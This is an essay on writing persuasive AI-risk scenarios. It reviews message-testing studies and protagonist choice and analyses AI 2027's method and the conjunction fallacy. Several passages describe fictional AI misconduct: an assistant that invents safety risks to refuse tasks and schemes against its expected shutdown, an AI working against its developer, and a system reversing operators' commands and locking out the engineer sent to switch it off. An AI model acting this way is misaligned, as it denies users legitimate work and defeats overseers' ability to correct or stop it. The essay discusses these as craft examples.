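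MaxDiff also can't show whether a message changed anyone's mind. A person already worried about layoffs will pick the layoffs message without learning anything from it.

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, has since run a randomized trial that comes closer to measuring change. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that 3,467 British adults took part in early 2026. The researchers measured willingness to act after people had read about different AI harms. On an index that set the top harm, environmental damage, at 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

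Extinction therefore came last in two countries, with two different methods, and the second time people had read more than a sentence. Together, the studies are better evidence against leading with extinction than either is alone. Jobs fell from first place to a middling score, perhaps partly because Trippenbach and colleagues had no environmental theme for jobs to compete with. Their focus groups suggest another reason. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of them as a political matter, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A story about a redundant accountant may therefore lead readers to sign up for a course rather than write to a politician.

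Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening and on harms to others, especially people they felt responsible for. The finding about anger is a reason for scenario writers to show who made the decision that led to the harm, since readers can't easily be angry at a trend. But the trial was a controlled setting, and messages that work in an experiment may fail outside it. *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund for this kind of research, lists that risk.

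Finally, Trippenbach and colleagues are not neutral. They come from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they argue in the same paper for a campaign based on everyday harms. They wrote both the strategy and the messages meant to test it. But they also say that early warnings about extinction moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want those warnings to do badly.

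### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Other critics object to extinction stories because AI already poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday for this reason. If these critics were right, a successful extinction scenario would hurt the people whom biased or careless AI systems are harming now, because readers would stop caring about them.

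Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. They took the headlines and opening lines of real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. One group read five items about existential risks, another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be.

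Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. Only the second experiment gave writers a reason for caution, because people who had read headlines about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment, which had 4,800 people.

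In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They rated the two about equally serious if they happened, which supports the idea that disbelief is the main obstacle.

The experiments tested only individual readers, and reading a few headlines is much less exposure than reading a whole scenario. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that funders, regulators and political institutions might still shift their attention even if individuals don't. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little political evidence that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, since attention to those harms has held steady or grown alongside it. Fear of harming other causes is therefore not a strong reason to avoid writing about extinction.

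### Starting with jobs to win support on extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues worry about extinction themselves, but they recommend campaigning on everyday harms because they expect the resulting laws to reduce catastrophic risks as well. Some people see this as a bait and switch.

Suppose a bookkeeper reads a scenario about AI replacing office staff and signs the petition at the end. The organizers then present the signature to a minister as support for a treaty against superintelligence. The bookkeeper wanted help with retraining, has no opinion on superintelligence, and would be right to feel cheated. If this becomes public, opponents can easily use it to dismiss everything else the organizers publish.

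The usual reply is that the concerns and their remedies overlap. After a chatbot contributes to a teenager's suicide, lawmakers might require safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers, and protection for whistleblowers. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the same measures would help against more dangerous systems. They compare this to how air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as "the environment". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits climate campaigners with making a global problem tangible by linking it to local harms like traffic pollution.

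Supporters of the reply admit that it might not work. Trippenbach and colleagues say that a campaign could stall at age limits for chatbots. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* calls the overlap its least proven claim, though it offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The death of Molly Russell, a girl who had seen harmful content on Instagram, prompted that law, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. The law does not yet provide control over the most powerful AI systems.

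How much the remedies overlap depends on the harm. They overlap fairly well for chatbots and children, because a regulator who can make a company test its model for dangerous advice could also make it test for dangerous abilities. They overlap much less for jobs, because an AI system could pass every safety test and still replace a bookkeeper, and a reliable, obedient system would be an even better replacement. So the jobs theme, which did best in the American survey, leads least naturally to policies against extinction.

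It is also unclear whether concerns about immediate and existential AI risks overlap. Hoes and Gilardi found that people's answers about the two kinds of risk formed distinct groups. This is some reassurance that one concern won't displace the other, but it gives campaigners little reason to hope that worry about jobs will turn into worry about extinction. People angry about jobs may also make demands that campaigners dislike. Leicht warns in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that the field is "summoning spirits it cannot control".

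A campaign can avoid the deception by being open about its purpose. PauseAI's *AI not just coming for your job* starts with work, then tells readers that AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than humans in every domain, and that leading scientists have warned this could end in human extinction. It asks for a pause in development, which might also help protect the bookkeeper's job. Anyone who signs up knows what they are supporting. A scenario can be just as open about its purpose, either in the plot or in a short note afterward. A story is probably a bait and switch if the writer would be embarrassed for readers to find out why it exists.

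Others would skip everyday harms. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, argues that most ordinary people and policymakers had never heard of extinction risk, so the task was to tell them about it. Alfour designed the campaign plan of ControlAI, whose staff of three persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* adds that listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment and take the danger more seriously when it is stated without shame. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of people became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic AI risks after reading a three-minute explanation of superintelligence.

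These are reasonable grounds for writing openly about extinction, but they contradict the surveys less than they seem to. A parliamentarian in a private meeting has time to ask questions and the power to act on the answers. A pilot study that measures concern also can't show that people will act. Since September 2026, far more people have heard the claim that AI could kill everyone, so repeating it may achieve less than explaining how it could happen.

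A large but survivable catastrophe is often a better choice than either extreme, and campaigners have paid it less attention. In the American survey, weapons of mass destruction did better than extinction, even though few people worry about them day to day. Readers know what an outbreak looks like, and some characters can survive to the end. The policies that would prevent an AI-assisted attack are also more like those that would prevent extinction than policies to save the bookkeeper's job would be. But the weapons theme appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so it may not suit every readership.

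The Seismic Foundation's survey can help writers match the risk to the reader. One group it identified, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, use AI a great deal, often work in mid-level office jobs and worry about losing them. Another, the World Guardians, are older and better off. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs but worry about future generations and about AI making decisions in war. Both groups vote and take part in civic life more than most people. A story about an office worker whose job disappears would probably hold the first group's attention, while the second might care more about a grandparent who sees what is happening to a grandchild.

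## Choosing whose life the story follows

A scenario can follow an everyday person, such as an office worker or a grandparent, but it doesn't have to. It can instead follow an expert who works on AI, an institution or an AI system, or it can make the reader the main character. The choice determines which events readers see for themselves and which they only hear about.

### Different views of one outbreak

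Suppose a writer wants to show an AI-assisted pandemic. A company tests its new model and finds that it gives real help to people trying to make a dangerous virus. A competitor is about to launch, so the company releases the model anyway. Eight months later, somebody uses it to make a virus that kills two million people.

A general narrative could follow the company, describing the test, the competitor's plans, the release and the outbreak in order so that readers understand how each event led to the next. *AI 2027* works this way, and so does *A friendly face another failure story*, which is about a company called MegaAI whose virtual assistant outperforms the average person on every standard test of intelligence. But a company can't fall ill or lose a child, so a story that follows one will probably cover the two million deaths in a single sentence.

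If an AI system narrates the story, readers can learn its motives. The narrator of *Agent 002* (Growiec, 2025) is an assistant made by a company called Misanthropic. It introduces itself as a helpful program with no feelings, then tells readers to disregard that description because it is the official version. It despises many of its users and invents safety risks to refuse tasks it dislikes. Once it learns that Misanthropic is training Agent 003, it expects the company to shut it down and decides to pursue its own goals. No human character could report these thoughts, which offer an explanation to readers who can't see why a helpful chatbot would turn on anyone.

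Following Agent 002 could mislead readers, though. It begins by mocking humans for assuming that any intelligent being must think as they do, but then resents its work, mourns its lost abilities and fears its replacement, much as a human employee would. A reader could easily conclude that AI is dangerous only if it is conscious and unhappy, whereas the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires only a very capable system with the wrong aims. The story's human characters are also barely developed. In Growiec's earlier story, *The best of all possible worlds*, an AI takes over the world, reduces war and cures cancer, then kills 85% of humanity for the sake of the environment. A story that follows such an AI can explain its decision, but it needs a human character to show what living through it was like.

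An expert insider, such as the researcher who ran the company's virus test, can take readers into the meeting where executives overrule her. Readers then know that particular people made the decision and could have made a different one. That can make them angry, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action in Social Change Lab's trial. But the writer has to explain the researcher's job before anyone can follow the plot, and having an expert as the main character makes AI look like a matter for specialists. A reader may finish the story simply hoping that somebody like her is working on the problem.

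An everyday protagonist could be a school bus driver. Each morning she has fewer children to collect, and her sister, a nurse, stops answering messages. Readers need no technical knowledge to understand this, and some of the two million deaths become empty seats that she can count. But she knows nothing about the company's test, so if the story stays with her throughout, it will be a moving story about a pandemic in which readers can't tell the virus from a natural one or see any connection to AI.

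Finally, the writer can put the reader in the driver's place, either by writing "you" or by building the story from facts about the reader's life. This brings the event closer to the reader than any other choice. But the writer of a published scenario doesn't know such facts about each reader, such as whether they have a sister, and a reader in the driver's place knows no more about the company's test than the driver does.

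### One victim or many

Campaigners who recommend following one person often cite the identifiable victim effect. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and Noetel describe an experiment, led by Ward for an honours thesis, that tested the effect on AI harms. The team used ChatGPT to draft pairs of short stories on subjects including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons, then edited them to keep features like length and tone consistent. In each pair, one story was about a single victim and the other gave statistics on the size of the problem. Each of 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia read one story, and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

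Concern rose after people read either kind of story. Some of that rise may be politeness, since people who have just read about AI hurting someone can guess which answer the researchers expect. Comparing the two kinds of story is more informative, because both groups were under the same pressure to give that answer.

People who read about one victim were slightly more concerned than those who read the statistics, who scored 0.06 points lower on the study's scale of concern (b = −0.06, p = 0.016). A gap this large would be fairly unlikely if the two kinds of story worked equally well. With about 900 people in each group, that p-value corresponds to an effect of roughly 0.1 SD, so the average reader of a one-victim story would be more concerned than about 54% of those who read the statistics.

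Ward and Noetel attribute the difference to vividness. People rated the one-victim stories as more vivid, which accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06-point difference. How controllable the risk seemed accounted for almost none of it.

The caption of a figure in the same post gives the opposite result, with the one-victim stories rated less vivid. The signs of the published numbers indicate that the caption is wrong. The researchers coded one-victim stories as 1 and statistical stories as 2, so a negative effect of story type means a lower value for the statistical stories. The effect through vividness, −0.04, is the effect of story type on vividness multiplied by the effect of vividness on concern. If vivid stories make people more concerned, the second effect is positive, so the first must be negative, which means the statistical stories were less vivid. The caption could be right only if vivid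 stories made people *less* concerned, and then the post's title would be bad advice. This reasoning relies on the signs and not on the vividness ratings themselves, but it leaves little doubt.

It is less certain that vividness caused the concern. The researchers randomly assigned people to stories, but they couldn't randomly assign how vivid a story seemed. People who were frightened by a story for other reasons might also have rated it as vivid.

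Research on charity gives even less reason to rely on the identifiable victim effect. In a well-known experiment by Kogut and Ritov (2005), 120 people read about either one sick child or eight who needed an expensive drug. Names and pictures made people more willing to contribute if there was one child, but not if there were eight. When other researchers repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans, enough to detect a much weaker effect, they found no difference in how much people would give or how distressed they felt.

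Lee and Feeley's (2016) meta-analysis of 41 results found an average correlation of 0.05, equivalent to a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) adjusted those data for publication bias, which arises because positive results are easier to publish, and the correlation fell to 0.002. They also failed to reproduce another classic experiment on the effect.

Ward and Noetel's result is about the same size as the unadjusted average. It could be due to chance, or it could be a small but real effect, since concern about a risk is a different outcome from a donation to a child. Either way, replacing a statistic with a named victim is unlikely to achieve much on its own.

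More encouragingly, the experiment's most compelling story was set in a hypothetical future and was about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. The other stories came from news reports. So at least in this experiment, an invented victim could be as compelling as real ones.

A LessWrong commenter on *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* doubted that the result applies to the risk of AI takeover, because takeover stories seem to backfire when they become too specific. The concern is fair, since readers already know that nerve agents exist and kill people but may disbelieve each added detail of a takeover. Ward and Noetel acknowledge that existential risks are hard to show through a victim. To make these risks vivid, they suggest telling people that AI systems could earn money and rent hardware until there were billions of them. This scenario has no victim either,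 though it is easier to imagine than the example they criticize, a puzzle about copying a strawberry cell by cell.

An everyday protagonist is useful mainly because she turns a general claim into events. Readers who are told that "the health system was overwhelmed" learn very little about what they would see if they drove a bus past the hospital. The case for using such a protagonist doesn't depend on the identifiable victim effect. The child in the charity experiments has a name and an illness but does nothing, while a protagonist makes plans, misunderstands things and changes her mind, and readers can follow her for several pages.

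### Putting the reader in the story

Trippenbach and colleagues argued that extinction messages fail partly because readers can't relate them to their own lives. The most direct remedy is to write the story about the reader, which until recently meant writing a separate story by hand for each person. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a system that uses AI to write these stories.

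Each participant first fills in a form about their circumstances. One language model writes an opening in which some event begins to affect them, a second predicts the consequences for their life, and a third turns both into a plot. The participant then continues the opening in their own words. Whenever they pause, a fourth model suggests a continuation, which they can accept or ignore.

The first experiment had 1,007 participants. One group spent about six minutes writing about a medical appointment that was 14 months away because the government had cut grants for training specialists. A second group read an expert-written story about a girl whose cancer was cured by immunotherapy. A third group used the writing system on an unrelated subject, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, had the same structure but dealt with a cyberattack on satellites, and its second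 group read a scenario from a NATO workshop. Afterwards, participants in both experiments rated how close the issue felt to them and said what they thought the government should do.

The figures below give the advantage of the personal story over each alternative, in SD:

| | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the fixed story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
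| Policy attitudes, compared with the fixed story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Having people write about their own lives made satellites and science funding feel closer to them by similar amounts. It changed their attitudes a great deal on satellites but only slightly on science funding. Making an issue feel closer therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will support a policy.

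Subtracting the table's first row from its second shows that fixed stories, which were the same for every reader, made the issues feel 0.44 and 0.52 SD closer than unrelated writing did. That is more than half the effect of the personal stories. The same subtraction for attitudes gives −0.06 and 0.13 SD. These figures are rough and have no margins of error, but they suggest that reading about somebody else made the issues feel closer and hardly affected what people wanted done about them.

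The first experiment wasn't an entirely fair comparison, because the fixed story was about a cure and the personal one was about a delay. People may respond more strongly to a threatened loss than to a success, whoever the main character is. In the second experiment, both stories were about a satellite attack, which makes its larger effect on attitudes more convincing. In both experiments, though, one group wrote a story while the other read one. People who write a story have to think of reasons for its events and might persuade themselves in the process. To tell whether the effect came from writing the story or from its being personal, researchers would need another group who read a finished story about their own lives.

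The results also suggest why general narratives leave readers cold. In both experiments, the personal stories worked mostly by reducing the number of people who felt that the issue had very little to do with them. Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared two explanations for the change in attitudes, a feeling that the issue was closer and absorption in the story. Closeness accounted for most of the effect they could explain, and absorption added nothing unless the issue also felt closer. They didn't randomly assign closeness, so this doesn't prove that it caused the change, but it fits Oschatz and Marker's finding that absorption explains little of a story's advantage. A reader may follow *AI 2027* with great interest and still regard it as something happening between two governments.

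Neither experiment was about AI risk, and one result suggests that an AI version might work less well than the satellite one, because many people have now heard something about the dangers of AI, especially since Coxon's resignation. In the science funding experiment, people who knew little about the subject changed their attitudes by 0.32 SD compared with those who read the fixed story, while people who knew more hardly changed theirs. The pattern was less clear for satellites.

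A campaign that used such a system would also give up control of its facts, because nobody could check ten thousand scenarios, each with its own AI-generated prediction of how the disaster would reach a particular person. With a single scenario, an editor can check the facts and correct any mistakes that critics find. A writer can use part of the method without the software, for example by leaving the protagonist's town unnamed and choosing a workplace most readers have been inside. In the 23,496 suggestions that Ashkinaze and colleagues analysed, the AI mainly supplied concrete details, and the participants added the first-person viewpoint and the feelings. The researchers had deliberately stopped the system from telling people what they thought or felt, which is a sensible rule for anyone writing in the second person.

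### Audie's letter

In July 2026, the American Alliance of Museums published *A Letter from the Frontlines of the AI-pocalypse*, in which a fictional young artist called Audie writes to her mother. Merritt, who runs the Alliance's centre for thinking about the future, presents the letter as the darkest plausible future AI could bring, and hopes it will encourage museums to use their influence to prevent that future. Merritt planned it as one of three scenarios, along with a hopeful one and a middling one.

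Audie thanks her mother for some cookies, which she can't bake herself because her apartment is too hot to run the oven. She can't find design work, since her old clients now use image generators, and she has sent 500 job applications in a month without getting a reply. The roommates allow each other three minutes in the shower, but whoever gets up first usually takes longer. They all hate the nearby data centre, which drains the reservoir and runs diesel generators when the power fails. Audie cools off at the art museum, although AI has replaced nearly all of the guards and front-desk staff, many of them artists she used to talk to. If she hasn't found work by December, she will go home to Chicago and apprentice in her aunt's plumbing business.

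Merritt uses the roommates to cover security, war and employment without sending Audie anywhere or having her explain a trend, since Audie is only telling her mother who pays the rent. Jet is a bike messenger, a job that exists because businesses no longer trust the internet with important documents. Eric piloted military drones until AI took over combat decisions. Lia is a home health aide, whose work is steady and badly paid. Merritt also uses the cookies to introduce the heat before anyone mentions the climate.

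After the letter, Merritt lists the data and projections behind it. Readers can check the evidence and find where it falls short without interrupting the story. One projection is that American data centres will consume up to 73 billion gallons of water by 2028, as much as about 730,000 households. The United States has more than 130 million households, so the national figure is far too small to explain Audie's rationed shower, which is believable only in a dry place with many data centres. Merritt adds that most of the water use will be in areas that already suffer from drought, and the letter would be stronger if it named one of them as Audie's home.

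The letter has the same weakness as the bus driver's story. Audie asks what idiots approved the data centre, and answers that local officials believed the company's promises of jobs. Readers learn nothing else about the decision that ruined her neighbourhood, such as who voted for it, whether anyone objected or what the company knew about the reservoir. If the letter makes them angry, they can be angry at the building but not at the particular people responsible for it.

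Merritt also excludes the risks that worry most AI-risk writers. In a note after the letter, Merritt describes an AI takeover as implausible, or so distant that it could distract from present problems. Many researchers would disagree, but an everyday letter suits Merritt's subject because job losses and water shortages happen slowly and in public, where Audie can notice them. She would see no sign of an AI system secretly working against its developers until very late.

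### Letting an ordinary character find out

A writer who wants to show loss of control through ordinary people has to bring some of its causes into their lives. A family gathering is useful for this, because relatives have different jobs and talk about them without much prompting.

A family is having lunch for a grandmother's eightieth birthday. Her son Martin arrives late from the control room of the regional water company. The AI system that manages the pumps reversed an instruction he gave that morning, and his manager told him to leave it because the system is usually right. His niece Priya, who answers phones for the council, says the council uses the same system for its traffic lights, and last week it locked out the engineer who came to switch it off for maintenance. Somebody changes the subject to the cake. The grandmother, who used to work at the waterworks, asks who would know how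 to run the pumps by hand. Martin can't think of anyone under sixty. The tap runs dry while his sister is washing up.

Nobody at the table understands what is happening. Martin knows about one reversed instruction and Priya about one locked-out engineer, but readers hear both and can put them together. Readers learn why the failure is dangerous from the grandmother's question, which she has a natural reason to ask. The writer has shown a system resisting correction and people losing the skills to manage without it, using only words the family would use.

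If a third relative works for the power grid and a fourth for an AI company, the lunch will read like a panel discussion. Most of the family should have nothing to contribute and want to talk about something else. The writer can check the draft by asking how each character knows what they say. Martin could plausibly know that a command failed, but not that the system had developed its own goals. If he announces that it has, readers will notice the writer speaking through him.

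When a cause is too far away for any relative to have seen, the writer can add a second viewpoint. The HBO series *Chernobyl* explains the accident through Valery Legasov, a chemist who works out why the reactor exploded, and shows its effects through Lyudmilla Ignatenko, whose husband is one of the firefighters sent to the site. Ward and Noetel mention the series as a case where vividness may have made people more afraid of nuclear power than they should be. An expert character doesn't guarantee accuracy and may make an exaggeration more convincing.

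A very short scenario may have no room for a second character. In that case, an ordinary job that brings the protagonist into contact with the decision is better than one chosen at random. The clerk who files the data centre's permit would see the company's water estimate, and could see that somebody had changed it. Like Audie, she is an everyday protagonist with no special role in AI, but she knows something Audie can only guess at.

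A story about one life also can't show scale. Readers of the birthday lunch don't know whether one town has lost its water or four hundred. *From Statistics to Individuals* (2026) addresses the same problem in graphics. It presents three interactive displays, about human and animal deaths, that let people move from a chart of a tragedy to the individuals in it and back. A qualitative study of people's reactions suggested that the displays could be powerful tools for raising awareness, though a study of that kind can't show how large any effect is. In prose, a writer can leave the kitchen for one paragraph, say how many other towns have no water, and return to the family. Merritt's list of data does something similar after the story has ended.

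### Characters who act

Audie copes very well. She joins a support group at the library, refuses to download the museum's chatbot and sends letters by post as a small act of rebellion. None of this affects the data centre. Readers may like her for how she copes, but they may also conclude that coping is all anyone can do.

After watching *The Day After*, people felt less able to prevent a nuclear war. A more capable protagonist might protect readers from that reaction. *Empowering Stories* (Isberner, Richter et al., 2018) tested whether strong characters make people feel more in control of their own lives. At least a week before the experiment, participants rated how well they could cope with difficult situations. They then read or watched three excerpts from Disney stories. Some were given scenes from *Pocahontas*, *Merida* and *Beauty and the Beast* in which the heroine stands up for herself.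 Others were given scenes from *Cinderella*, *Rapunzel* and *Snow White* in which she is passive or submissive. Afterwards, everyone rated themselves again.

People felt more confident after reading about the strong heroines than about the passive ones, but only if the stories had absorbed them. In a second experiment, the researchers tried to change how absorbed people became by showing them a positive or negative review before the story, a method that had worked in earlier research. Readers who became more absorbed, and identified more with a strong protagonist, again felt more in control.

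The first experiment had only 77 participants, and its effects may have been temporary. Feeling able to cope with life is also different from believing that one can influence an AI company. Ward and Noetel's results suggest that a sense of control has little to do with how concerned people become. If it helps at all, it would help later, when a worried reader decides whether to act.

A strong protagonist doesn't have to win. The permit clerk could copy the altered water estimate and take it to a council meeting, where she loses by one vote. She has done something that readers could do themselves, and they can see that one more person might have changed the result. Letting her defeat the AI alone would be a mistake, because readers would learn that stopping it takes a heroine, and most of them don't think of themselves as one.

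### Whose everyday life

Stories about ordinary life with AI are less common than their usefulness would suggest. In 2020, researchers interviewed 25 scholars from fields including computing, literature and AI ethics about the stories people tell about AI. The scholars said these stories offer a choice between extremes, in which AI either destroys us or solves everything. They thought that stories about everyday realities were missing, and that these get less attention because they are less sensational and bring in less advertising money. The study recorded the scholars' opinions rather than counting stories, and it took place before most people had used a chatbot. But the scholars' explanation still seems right for news coverage.

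Several of the scholars' complaints were about who gets to tell the stories, and an everyday protagonist doesn't solve that problem. Writers usually pick somebody they themselves find ordinary. Audie has a master's degree in art, parents who have paid off their mortgage, and an aunt who will teach her a trade if everything fails. She is a sensible choice for Merritt's readers, many of whom work in museums and know people like her. Lia, the home health aide, might have written a very different letter from the same apartment. She has kept her job, so her fears about AI may concern the software that schedules her visits, or what happens to her patients when the power goes out.

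The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to choose a protagonist who resembles the intended readers. In the large repetition of Kogut and Ritov's experiment, some people read about children with American names and others about children with Russian names. The American participants were no more willing to help the American children. In another experiment, 972 people read an article about floods in a country they felt attached to, an article about floods in a country they didn't, or a general article on climate change and flooding. The article about the country they felt attached to produced stronger emotions, but no difference in how risky people thought climate change was, or in what they would support or do about it.

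Resemblance might matter more for AI and jobs, where people can easily believe that the danger is real but will happen to someone else. *Other People's Problems*, a conference paper from August 2026, describes surveys comparing how music industry workers and undergraduates rate the threat to their own work and to other people's. A reader who sees the danger as someone else's could read about an illustrator being made redundant and feel sorry for illustrators without worrying about their own job. If the writer wants that reader to feel personally exposed, the protagonist should have the reader's job or one very close to it. If the aim is concern for others, which also predicted willingness to act in the British trial, someone the reader depends on, such as their child's teacher or their parent's carer, may be a better protagonist.

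Writers should be most careful when they choose a protagonist whose life they don't know. A novelist in London writing about a warehouse worker in Manila who has lost his job to a robot could get his shift, his debts and his opinion of the robot wrong. Readers in London would miss mistakes that readers in Manila would notice at once, and would remember them as fact because the story was vivid. Before publishing, the writer should show the draft to someone who does the protagonist's job and ask what would worry them, since the answer may be a better story.

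## Building a believable sequence of events and stating how likely it is

At the birthday lunch, the tap runs dry because an AI system has taken charge of the pumps and hardly anyone remembers how to work them by hand. Readers may wonder whether that could happen and how likely it is. Adding causes and details can make the events easier to believe, but each addition makes it less likely that they will happen exactly that way. So the writer has to build a sequence that makes sense and tell readers how far to trust it. *AI 2027* is a useful case because it explains its method, many readers misunderstood how confident its authors were, and enough time has passed to check some of its predictions.

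### Building *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to the middle of 2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They weren't aiming for a particular ending. They finished the "race" ending first, in which AI kills almost everyone, and then added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises.

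In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk research, co-author Eli Lifland says the first draft dates from early 2024, more than a year before publication. The team spent some time trying to write a happier ending in which humanity had more than two or three months to make its AI safe. They couldn't make the international politics seem realistic, which Lifland thinks was worth learning. They might not have noticed the problem if they had only written an outline.

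About 25 tabletop exercises also informed the scenario. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes the format, in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours acting out what happens after April 2027, when an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The project starts the games there because it considers this the last point that is anywhere close to a robust prediction. In some games, governments let the leading company take power. In others, China invades Taiwan, and a few end in world war. If one starting point can lead to such different outcomes, no single account of 2028 can be very likely.

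More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of experts on AI technology and governance. After publication, the team offered $100 to anyone who found an error and at least $250 to anyone whose argument would have substantially changed the story.

The authors put most of their evidence in separate supplements, with a panel of figures beside the main text. The forecasts in these supplements shaped the story in different ways. Lifland told AXRP that the forecast of computing power came early and went more or less straight into the plot. For the AI's goals, the team listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely, although Lifland recalls giving it a probability of only about 10% or 20%. The forecasts of when superhuman AI would arrive came later and mainly explained the authors' reasoning. They made few changes to the story because moving it to 2028 or 2029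 would have required a lot of rewriting.

### A procedure for a smaller project

Someone writing four pages about a town's water supply can't run 25 exercises, but can copy the order of work. Writers for the public usually choose the harm first, so they need an extra step at the beginning:

1. **Work backwards from the harm.** List the events it couldn't happen without. The town can't lose its water for a week if somebody on duty can still run the pumps.
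2. **Write forwards from today, one period at a time.** Start with things that have already happened somewhere. After each event, ask what the company, the regulator and the staff would sensibly do about it. If one phone call would solve the problem, somebody has to make the call and fail.
3. **Act out the middle once.** Give a friend the part of the water company's manager and another the part of the regulator. One of them will probably try something the writer hadn't considered.
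4. **Write it again from the beginning.** The writer now knows which early events the ending depends on.
5. **Ask an expert which event they believe least.** For this story, the expert should be a water engineer. "Is this realistic?" invites a polite yes.
6. **Keep a list of sources.** Mark which events have happened before, which ones experts expect, and which are guesses.

The second step catches a common fault, in which characters do nothing because the plot requires it. Wei Dai, a reader of *AI 2027*, found a possible example in the scene where the company catches its AI system, Agent-4, working against it, and Agent-4 doesn't fight back. In a reply quoted in the AI Futures Project's round-up of responses, Kokotajlo said he had thought of this objection but kept the scene because there were several possible explanations. Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics,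 or the committee might have acted before Agent-4 found out. These are reasonable answers, but readers of a public-facing scenario won't see a discussion held after publication, so a sentence of explanation in the story would have helped them more.

The AI Futures Project also tried not to make the plot depend too heavily on AI being able to manipulate people, because its overall forecast would be the same without that ability. If experts disagree about whether AI could do something, other writers can likewise try to construct a plot in which the harm could happen without it.

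### The price of detail

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman surveyed 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

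Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) and warned that it makes detailed scenarios seem more probable than they are. A writer who explains each event well will mislead readers in the same way without meaning to.

The remedy is to calculate the chance of the whole sequence by multiplying the chance of the first event by the chance of the second if the first has happened, and so on. To use an invented figure, suppose the writer of the water story gives each event an 80% chance if all the earlier ones have happened.

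| Event | Chance that everything so far has happened |
|---|---|
| The water company lets an AI system run its pumps | 80% |
| The system works well, and most of the pump operators lose their jobs | 64% |
| The company stops requiring a person to approve each command | 51% |
| The system begins reversing instructions that conflict with its targets | 41% |
| Managers tell staff to leave it alone | 33% |
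| The system makes a serious mistake during a dry summer | 26% |
| Nobody on duty can run the pumps by hand | 21% |
| The town has no water for a week | 17% |

Each event in the table is likely on its own, but by the fourth the story is more likely to be wrong than right. The result also depends heavily on the probability given to each event. At 90% per event, the whole story has a 43% chance, and at 70% it has a 6% chance. Hardly anyone can tell a 70% event from a 90% one, so the final number is only a rough guide.

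Sceptics can misuse this arithmetic, because anyone can make a future look impossible by dividing it into enough steps. The 17% is the chance of this particular route, and the town could also lose its water if hackers got into the system or a bad update stopped the pumps. If there were three other routes with a 10% chance each, and all four were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 39%. It is also a mistake to estimate the chance of each event as if the earlier ones hadn't happened. A company that has already dismissed its operators is much more likely to have nobody on duty who can run the pumps.

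Details about the family barely weaken the scenario. Strictly speaking, the grandmother's age and the cake make the exact story less likely, but the tap would still run dry without them, and no reader will take them as predictions. In a general narrative, nearly every detail is another claim about what a company or government will do. Apart from any emotional effect, an everyday protagonist lets the writer make the scene vivid while keeping the chain of causes short.

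### Leaving room for surprises

A writer who always chooses the most likely next event will describe a future in which nothing surprising happens. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month would always leave it out, yet the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about 67%.

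One reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* wrote an alternative timeline in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests all slow AI down. The project replied that each shock might have a 30% chance, so none belonged in a story made of likely events, but that at least one would probably happen. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 66% (1 − 0.7³), and the chance of all three is under 3%.

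A future with no shocks is still more likely than any other single combination. The chance of a crash with no war and no unrest, for example, is about 15%. The authors could therefore choose the most likely version of events and still expect it to be wrong. A war over Taiwan would make a market crash more likely, so the shocks aren't independent, and the true chance of at least one shock would be somewhat lower than 66%.

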